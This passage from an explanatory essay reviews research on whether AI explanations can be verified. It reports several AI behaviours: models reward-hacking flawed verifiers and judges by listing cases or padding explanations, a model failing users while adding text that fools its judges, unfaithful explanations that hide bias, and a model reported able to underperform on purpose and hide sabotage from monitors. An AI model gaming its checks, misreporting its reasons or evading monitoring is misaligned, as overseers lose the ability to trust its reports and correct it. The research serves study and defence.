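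Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier also accepted near misses, it was accepting almost everything by about the 50th training step, so the rewards no longer distinguished good outputs from bad ones and accuracy stalled. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy levelled off below 90% when that word usually appeared alongside sound working, but fell almost to zero when it appeared in a style of answer that got the arithmetic wrong.

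The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Random errors can also lower final performance when the training budget is fixed, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected correct ones more often in some formats than in others. Training without corrections lowered the model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrections raised it to between 31% and 32%.

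### Rules that only list the cases

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 puzzles, each of which describes some trains and marks the ones that go east. The model has to give a general rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the rule labels every train in the puzzle correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes this check but doesn't explain why those trains go east.

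Helff and colleagues detect such lists with isomorphic perturbation testing. A program renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties, so the puzzle is logically the same. It then applies the model's original output to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because its train names no longer appear. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one.

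The table shows some of the models. The second column shows whether training used a program's verdicts as rewards. For OpenAI's models, this is Helff and colleagues' presumption.

| Model | Program's verdicts as rewards | Real rules, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
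| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | No | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% under the simple verifier, far above GPT-5's 50%. The comparison between model types is weaker than Helff and colleagues suggest. No model in the "no" groups took a shortcut, but neither did several models in the other groups, and GPT-5 nano alone accounted for nearly three quarters of all shortcuts.

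Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the verifier. With the simple verifier, the model's reward began to diverge from its score on renamed puzzles about halfway through the 500 training steps, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, no gap appeared. They ran each version only once, on one type of puzzle.

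A benefits office could run a similar test by changing Mara's name and file number but not her dates. This would catch an explanation that depends on her name being on some list, but not one that treats two years of total residence as continuous, because changing her name doesn't affect that mistake. To catch it, the office would need a case that should have a different outcome, such as an applicant with the same total and a two-month gap.

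### Judges that reason before scoring

When no program can check an output, developers often use a language model as judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in writing before scoring. They used the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. They then trained three other models to answer users' requests, with a small judge's score as the reward.

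Judges that scored without reasoning all led to reward hacking. The trained models got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. An ordinary test of how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b would not have predicted the difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 88 out of 100 for agreement, slightly above the 86 of a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

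The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the small reasoning judge. The model consistently failed to do what users asked and added text that led judges to rate its responses highly. Even after the judge's instructions were rewritten to target this behaviour, gpt-oss-120b still overrated the responses. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's responses to a baseline's about 90% of the time, which ranked the model above Gemini 2.5. The other two trained models scored lower on the benchmark.

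The small judges may have learned to make the same mistakes as gpt-oss-120b. They were trained on its written reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoning judges trained on the scores alone led to the usual reward hacking. This can't fully explain the result, because the responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. The responses were open-ended answers, and we don't know whether explanations would be easier or harder to fake.

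### Predicting which flaw training will find

Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes produces, so it won't find every flaw in a judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first flaw it will exploit from two factors: the share *p* of outputs in which the model already produces some pattern, and the share *f* of those that the judge wrongly accepts. If the model writes *N* outputs per training step, the pattern earns about

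$$N \times p \times f$$

rewards per step, which they call its exposure. Their runs used 256 outputs per step. If a model writes a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 20% of the time, the pattern earns about two rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only 0.7 if the model writes it 0.3% of the time. Training should therefore find the first pattern sooner, even though the judge usually rejects it.

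Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems in 36 main runs, using seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. The model exploited a flaw in the judge in 12 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have worked in six of those runs, and from the model's starting habits alone in two.

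All 12 runs used hard problems. At first, the exploitable judges accepted only about a fifth of outputs on these problems, so a successful exploit was often the only accepted output in its group. Such an exploit changed the model about 2.6 times as much as one on easy problems. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also gave little protection against exploitation. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its hard-problem runs, compared with one run in three for a judge with 93.3% accuracy.

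The experiment was somewhat artificial because the model almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues first had to train it to do so, using examples, about a quarter of which contained the patterns. In six later runs they cut this share to between 3% and 3.8%, and exposure still identified the first flaw every time. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after that, when a pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over. The method also needs a list of patterns in advance, so it can't predict a flaw nobody has thought of.

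### Training on the reasons themselves

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, rewarded a model based on the reasons it cited. The model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, given ten facts such as the user's role. The policies are short programs, so another program can work out exactly which facts settle each decision. That program scores each explanation from 0 to 1, deducting for missing or irrelevant facts.

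They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this exact verifier and with several flawed ones. They also measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They took this measurement before training for every verifier in the table except the language-model verifier, which they measured after training. The trained model's true score started at 0.73.

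| Verifier that supplied the reward | Pairs ranked wrongly | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Language model identifies the cited facts | 9% | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 5% of facts | 4% | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of facts | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Ignores irrelevant facts, rewards covering the relevant ones | 13% | 0.69 |
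| Ignores irrelevant facts, rewards citing enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |

With the last verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, and in one case cited eight facts when three decided the outcome. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's average score on new cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. If a benefits office used such a reward, its letters might list Mara's dates, income, postcode, age and telephone number. The caseworker would find every fact she needed but couldn't tell which ones decided the case.

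Checking only the decision failed for another reason. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so every output in a group received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that over-generous verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones with the same amount of misranking. For this estimate, they used a second audit and adjusted for training steps that taught the model nothing. The table doesn't clearly show the difference, since random errors on 15% of facts did about as much harm as ignoring irrelevant facts in the run with 13% misranking. In ten replication runs with other software and models, the verifier in the table's last row always lowered the true score compared with exact rewards. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and they could not explain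 why it was smaller.

The good result with a language model as judge comes from a single run. The judge only had to identify which facts the explanation cited, so the result is weak evidence about judges that assess a whole argument.

### How well the remedies work

Developers can repair a verifier each time training exposes a flaw. During work on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to produce output that overwhelmed the judge. The researchers added another check and saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, though, blocking the exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the model began exploiting another pattern.

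Retraining the verifier against an opponent that searches for its flaws should find more of them than waiting for them to appear. The sneaky prover in OpenAI's game plays this role for wrong answers, and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a similar contest between a model that searches for exploits and one that detects them. For explanations, direct evidence supports a simpler remedy. Arunkumar and colleagues' exact verifier deducts marks for irrelevant facts, which removes the reward for padding.

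A held-out verifier, which plays no part in training, can reveal reward hacking. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that a model that has really improved should pass both the training verifier and the held-out one, while a model that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier should fail the held-out one. But Liu and colleagues' model failed its users and still scored highly with two judges that had not supplied its rewards. A held-out verifier should therefore use a different method from the training verifier, such as a logic solver or a person with access to the records. Developers also shouldn't use its verdicts to choose between trained models, or they will select for its mistakes too.

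Some evidence supports using equivalent restatements to test explanations, since the rules in Helff and colleagues' study are meant to explain the labels. Their program can rename trains in the puzzles without changing their meaning because the puzzles are already in a formal language. For a legal argument in prose, someone would first have to confirm that the restatement means the same thing, which raises the translation problems described earlier.

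Egashira and colleagues ran the training experiment closest to human spot checks, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect program at regular intervals. The experiment tested only answers, not explanations. Using the program on every tenth step was mostly enough where accuracy would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept triggering the flawed verifier's false acceptances while also getting the sums right. At 256 outputs per step, checking one step in ten over 500 steps means 12,800 judgements, far too many for people reading long explanations.

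People can do much less checking if they only need to detect whether a model is exploiting the verifier. Liu and colleagues discovered their model's behaviour by reading its responses, after two strong judges had missed it. If 5% of accepted explanations exploit a flaw, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The reviewer still has to recognise the exploit, which in Mara's case means comparing the explanation with the rule and her residence record instead of judging how well it reads.

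## Does a verified explanation show how the model reached its answer?

An explanation can pass every check described so far without being the reason for the model's answer. Suppose a model is choosing between two applicants for a job that requires punctuality. It recommends Daniel over Peter, explaining that Daniel was on time for his interview and Peter was five minutes late. Both facts are true, and if punctuality is the deciding requirement, the conclusion follows. Someone then changes only Daniel's race in the file, and the model recommends Peter, citing his longer experience.

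The argument for Daniel is as good as before, but it applies equally to both versions of the file, so it can't explain why the model's answers differ. A verifier that reads only the explanation would miss this, because faithfulness depends on how the model answers when the file is different.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this kind. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It didn't cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. When its decision differed between two versions of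 an application, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

### Measuring counterfactual influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, who use the measure to audit what models report about their own answers, define a factor's influence as the probability that the answer changes when something else takes the factor's place:

$$\Delta_j = \Pr_{v \sim \mathcal{P}_j}\big(M(x^{\setminus j,v}) \neq M(x)\big)$$

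Here *M*(*x*) is the model's answer to the input *x*, *v* is a random replacement for factor *j* from a set of alternatives $\mathcal{P}_j$, and $x^{\setminus j,v}$ is the input with that replacement. To estimate the influence of Daniel's race, an auditor submits the file *n* times with randomly chosen alternatives and counts the share of answers that differ from the original. The standard error of this estimate is

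$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}}$$

If the true influence is 50%, an estimate from three queries (the default in Zhang and colleagues' experiments) has a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 queries. Weak influences are harder to find. If 4% of replacements change the answer, an auditor who makes three queries will see no change 88% of the time, and would need 74 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

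The auditor also has to allow for answers that vary by chance. If the model changes its recommendation 5% of the time when it gets exactly the same file, a measured influence of 5% is not evidence of a real effect. Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by comparing how often approvals become rejections with how often rejections become approvals. Random changes should occur about equally in both directions, so a large imbalance suggests a real effect.

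Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposed factors that might matter, and others rewrote the applications to add or remove each one. In hiring, the effects of gender and race that the models' explanations didn't cite were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and all favoured women or Black applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports effects in the same directions across 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled applicants. About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the rewriting may have changed more than the intended factor.

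### What single-factor tests miss

Changing one factor at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a model recommends anyone who is punctual or has five years' experience, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing either fact alone leaves the answer the same, so the measured influence of each is zero, but changing both would reverse the answer. Race might also matter only for applicants who arrive late, in which case a test on Daniel, who is punctual, would not detect its influence.

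Testing every combination would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with each factor that an auditor can keep or replace. Five factors give 32 versions of a file, and 20 give over a million. Zhang and colleagues accept the limitation because each version requires at least one query.

An auditor who changes only the word for Daniel's race can also miss the effect of race, because the model may still infer it from his name, school or address. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs leave out protected characteristics. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses names to signal gender and gives models identical résumés under different names, a method economists first used on human employers.

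### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers were studying the faithfulness of models' explanations before today's large language models existed. Hase and Potts recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) that Turpin et al. drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 by showing that models could interpret the evidence selectively in their chains of thought to reach a conclusion that seemed settled in advance. In the same year, Lanham et al. tested how much the chain of thought affected the final answer. Many later studies plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer, the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it.

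Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites earlier rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young also tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

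The answer shown to the user can also leave out an influence that appears in the chain of thought. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a misleading hint. In more than half, the visible answer did not acknowledge the hint. The chain of thought did acknowledge it in most of those cases, and only 11.8% of all the cases had no acknowledgement in either place. A caseworker who sees only the final explanation can therefore miss many influences that someone reading the whole chain would see.

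Hint tests will become less informative if newer models stop following the hints. They also provide little evidence about ordinary decisions, where the prompt rarely includes a hint such as a professor's opinion.

### Explanations that predict new answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that needs no planted hints. An explanation that shows how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In their example, a model assesses heart disease in two patients who differ only in age, and gives different answers. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age, which would help the observer predict the second.

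The observer, itself a language model, sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to a new question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then calculate the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc is the observer's accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, so NSG is 33%.

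Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from real datasets about health, business and ethics. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. This accounts for some of the interactions that single-factor tests miss. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five observers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 36.5%.

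Much of this benefit may have little to do with self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The consistent drop is evidence that models have some special access to how they decide. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained, perhaps because models that give the same answer often use similar criteria.

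Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

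An explanation can also do well on this test while leaving out race. If race changes the model's decision in 4 cases out of 100, an observer who knows only the model's other criteria can still predict the other 96. The positive results from Mayne and colleagues are therefore compatible with the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were no more common when race or sex changed than when neither did, but this average can't rule out rare effects.

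It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model can edit an input so that its own answer changes. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family but saw no clear trend among commercial models.

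### Training models to report their reasons

Hase and Potts turned the predictive test into a training method. A model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the cue's effect. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

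On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training rewards accurate reporting, so a model may still follow the cue. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers that it was fine.

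The improvement carried over to cues that the model had not seen in training. On a score out of 100 that combines detections and false alarms, the result rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Training on more varied changes to the question improved predictions by about 2 points, and some of that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. The models seem to have learned to report a recognisable kind of influence. A name that shifts a hiring decision by a few points would probably be much harder for them to report.

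Newer models may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

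OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Fortune (2026) reports that a new architecture keeps part of Astra's reasoning out of natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues objected that the original coverage had caused undue alarm. If Fortune's report is right, a chain of thought could be accurate but leave out some of the reasoning.

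### Making the explanation produce the decision

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a program derive the decision from the stated reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Language models translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formulas. A logic solver then derives the decision, and a related solver finds the smallest set of conditions whose change would reverse it. If VERDICT reports that a patient is ineligible because the trial requires stage IV cancer, changing that condition in the formulas must change the decision.

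Ordinary language-model matchers came with no such guarantee. The researchers had a language model edit the records of patients these matchers had rejected, so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. The matchers then changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. Even if every invalid edit had left the decision unchanged, the best matcher would have changed its decision after only about 81% of the valid ones.

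VERDICT was also somewhat more accurate than the alternatives. With GPT-5 mini, its results differed from the official judgements on 59 of 363 pairs of patients and trials. Thirty-one of these differences concerned what to assume about missing information, and ten came from mistranslation. The records were synthetic, so real ones would probably be harder to handle.

Faithfulness is guaranteed only for the steps after the formulas are written. If a similar system handled Mara's case, her postcode couldn't affect the solver unless it appeared in the rule, but it could affect the language model that reads her file. The model might accept an ambiguous lease as proof of continuous residence for applicants in one area and mark that proof as missing for applicants in another. In both cases, the solver's explanation would faithfully report the inference but not why the premises differed.

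*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a weaker connection between explanation and answer. The model writes its reasoning as a list of operations, without intermediate results or the final answer. A separate system then tries to carry out the steps without seeing the original question. With GPT-4o mini, it recovered 98% of the model's correct answers on school maths problems but only 39% on HotpotQA, where questions require facts that the steps don't contain.

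Yang's test helps find gaps in an explanation by checking whether the steps are enough to reach the answer. Passing doesn't show that the model used those steps. Someone who already knew the answer could write steps that pass, just as Kim and Lee's translator could replace a solver's argument with a different one.

### How short can an exact explanation be?

An explanation of a model's general behaviour faces another limit, which is its length. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* considers explanations that take inputs, produce the same outputs as the model, and allow someone to verify them without access to it. Let *B* be a finite list of the model's inputs and outputs, |*E*| the length of the complete explanation, and *K*(*B*) the length of the shortest program that reproduces *B*. Then, for some constant *c*,

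$$|E| \geq K(B) - c$$

Anyone who has an exact explanation can run it on each input to get the model's output. The explanation plus a little code for running it is therefore a program that reproduces *B*, so the two together can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

An explanation's length has to include everything needed to apply and check it. For a hiring model, "recommend the punctual applicant" takes 32 characters. A full count would add the program that decides from a file whether an applicant is punctual, a description of the cases the rule covers, a list of exceptions, and any certificate that the explanation is correct. The program that reads the file may itself be a language model, in which case the 32 characters leave out nearly all of the length.

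Exceptions alone can make an explanation long. If the rule predicts 95% of 10,000 decisions, an exact explanation has to identify the other 500. If they follow no pattern, this takes about 2,860 bits, or roughly 360 characters, eleven times the length of the rule.

An approximate explanation can be short because it doesn't have to list its exceptions, but *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that covers only one kind of case can also be short, if that kind is easy to describe. Even an exact explanation can be short if the exceptions have a short description, such as "applicants over 50".

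The bound barely limits an explanation of a single decision, since a tiny program can reproduce one answer. It depends on the complexity of the model's behaviour, not the model's size, so a huge model that applied the benefit rule perfectly could have a short explanation. The bound also compares only inputs and outputs, so an explanation that meets it might still differ greatly from the model's internal process.

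### When checking the answer is enough

Fok and Weld argue that people can judge a recommendation by verifying it. This is true when the evidence and the rules determine the answer. A correct proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. If the benefit rule leaves no discretion and the caseworker has confirmed every premise, Mara qualifies even if her postcode led the model to approve her. Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning would not change what the caseworker should do.

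It could matter for other applicants. Suppose the model writes correct explanations for qualified people in Mara's area but tells equally qualified people elsewhere that their evidence is incomplete. Every approval would pass the caseworker's check. The office would have to compare areas or resubmit files with different postcodes to notice the problem.

In hiring, the rules often don't settle the answer. If Daniel is more punctual and Peter has more experience, a model can defend either choice, and race may determine which defence the employer reads. If Daniel claims that he lost the job because of his race, a good argument for Peter doesn't answer the claim, which is about what caused the decision. Some laws also require tests across many applicants. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, which *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* cites, requires bias audits of automated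 hiring tools. For both Daniel's claim and a bias audit, repeated tests on the model and comparisons of its decisions are better evidence than its own explanation.

Developers overseeing a model also need to know the real causes of its actions. They can't rely on a plausible justification for each action to rule out sabotage, because a deceptive model would supply one. The chain of thought is still worth reading, but OpenAI's results for Astra mean that finding no sign of sabotage there is weak evidence that none occurred. OpenAI concludes that developers need other ways to audit models.

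An employer deciding whether to use the model on the next thousand applicants needs to predict how it will behave, and an approximate explanation may be good enough for that. The employer should first measure how often predictions based on the explanation are wrong, separately for each group of applicants, because the average error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher.

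## Why would a provider offer explanations that can be checked?

The benefits office can compare Mara's explanation with her lease, but to find out whether her postcode changed the answer, it has to resubmit altered versions of her file to the same model. The provider, the company that supplies the model, decides whether customers can do that, how much of the model's reasoning they see, and whether to train the model for checkability.

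### What checkable explanations cost

Providers compete on accuracy, and training for legibility lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's model on grade-school maths by about 20 percentage points. Checking also takes computation. For each question, Gupta and colleagues' step-by-step system wrote about as much text as eight ordinary attempts. A provider that charges by the amount of text can pass the cost of the extra text on to customers, but one that sells flat subscriptions has to absorb it.

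Clear reasons make mistakes easier to prove. Suppose the office refuses Mara and explains in its letter that any night spent elsewhere breaks continuous residence. If that misreads the rule, her lawyer can quote the sentence, and so can everyone else the office refused on the same ground. A letter that mentions only "insufficient residence" would give them much less evidence of the mistake.

Demanding reasons can also make decisions worse. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) warns that someone who has to act on a system's recommendation may reject the best option for one that is easier to defend.

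Rivals can learn from a model's reasoning too. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its own reasoning model, R1, and their maths scores rose sharply. A competitor could do much the same if it collected enough reasoning from another company's model.

### What a provider gains

Some customers can't buy a model without evidence for its decisions. According to *Pramana* (2026), New York's financial regulator expects insurers to show a rational and statistically significant relationship between the variables in their AI underwriting and the risk they insure. *Pramana* proposes to meet this expectation with inferences that an examiner can rerun step by step. But a rerun shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The insurer would still need data on many customers to show, for example, that a postcode predicts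 claims.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes a bank's ability to explain a credit decision from its ability to reproduce it. A bank can keep the inputs, outputs and intermediate messages itself, but it can't guarantee on its own that it will be able to reproduce the decision later, because the provider may have replaced the model by then. This gives providers a commercial reason to keep old versions available.

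Checkable explanations might also reduce disputes. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 applications a year, 800 people appeal, and each appeal costs $500 to hear. If better explanations persuade a quarter of those 800 that the refusal was right, and they don't appeal, the office saves $100,000. But if the same explanations lead another 100 people to appeal wrong refusals, and each wins $3,000 in benefits, the office pays out $300,000 more, plus the cost of hearing their appeals. A public office ought to welcome those corrections, but a private insurer may not, and a provider can charge the insurer only for what it values.

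The last gain is that engineers can debug faster if they can see where the model's reasoning went wrong. This is a good reason for a provider to produce and study that reasoning, but not to show it to anyone else.

### Why buyers may not pay for the difference

Suppose a checkable explanation saves an office $3 of caseworkers' time per case and costs the provider $2 more to produce than a merely persuasive one. If the office could tell the two apart, it would pay between $2 and $3 extra, and both sides would gain. If it can't, and it believes half the providers who advertise checkable explanations really supply them, it will pay at most $1.50 extra. The genuine providers then lose at least 50 cents per case and stop offering checkable explanations. Buyers come to expect fewer genuine providers and offer less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper about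 used cars.

Offices can't easily avoid the problem by reading samples, because readers may prefer an argument written after the fact to the model's own reasoning, as participants did in the study by Palod and colleagues.

In theory, suppliers will disclose their quality voluntarily if it is easy to verify. The best one publishes its results, the second best then has to publish or buyers will assume it is average, and so on down to the worst. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this process often stops early because suppliers disclose selectively, delay bad news or hide it in complex disclosures.

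They also ran an experiment in which participants worked through ten rounds on each of three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were bad, with quality defined by both a system's accuracy and the quality of its data. Without information about either, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned little from experience.

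Showing participants only the accuracy scores helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of such systems. But even when Erlei and colleagues showed everything, participants handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. A provider that discloses honestly may therefore get less business than its system's accuracy justifies.

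The experiment was about accuracy, which a provider can state in one number. Checkability has no standard measure, but an office could measure it by giving caseworkers 200 wrong explanations from each of two suppliers and counting how many they accept. If the caseworkers accept 20% from one supplier and 10% from the other, the gap is nearly three times its standard error. One local office may find this too expensive, but a national agency could do it once for all its offices.

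The provider's terms may restrict checking. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that six restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. *Silent Updates* points out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025. That dispute was between competitors, so it is weak evidence that a provider would use the clause against a customer or an independent auditor. An auditor with no legal budget might still decide against benchmarking because of the risk.

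### Who shows the model's reasoning

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought but not the original. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the model. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning in February 2025, but in May it began to summarise long reasoning in its Claude 4 models. In its developer documentation, it described this as a way to prevent misuse, and customers who wanted the full text could ask the sales team. Google moved Gemini 2.5 to summaries in the same month. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. Providers revise these policies with new models, so some may have changed since.

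OpenAI's monitoring argument deserves some weight. The company did not want to train the chain of thought to be polite or follow policy, so that monitors could see what the model was really doing. If customers could read all of it, OpenAI would be under pressure to clean it up, and the cleaned-up version might reveal less.

A summary is a poor substitute for the original reasoning when an auditor needs to check it, though, because the model that writes the summary can leave out an influence acknowledged in the reasoning. Visible answers often left out such influences in Young's experiments with hints.

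The raw text matters less to Mara's caseworker, who needs an argument with dates and documents she can look up. The model can write that argument separately, as Kim and Lee's translator does, so a provider can supply a checkable argument for a decision and still keep the chain of thought secret. Competitors could train on the arguments too, but they would learn less from them about how the model searches for an answer.

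### What the law requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her credit. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

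The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be true as well as intelligible, so a plausible story isn't enough. The court also held that a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complicated formula. It suggested that a company might satisfy it by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual influence that researchers measure.

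Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A provider therefore can't settle the matter itself by claiming secrecy. But the person affected may never see the information, and would then have to rely on an official to check it.

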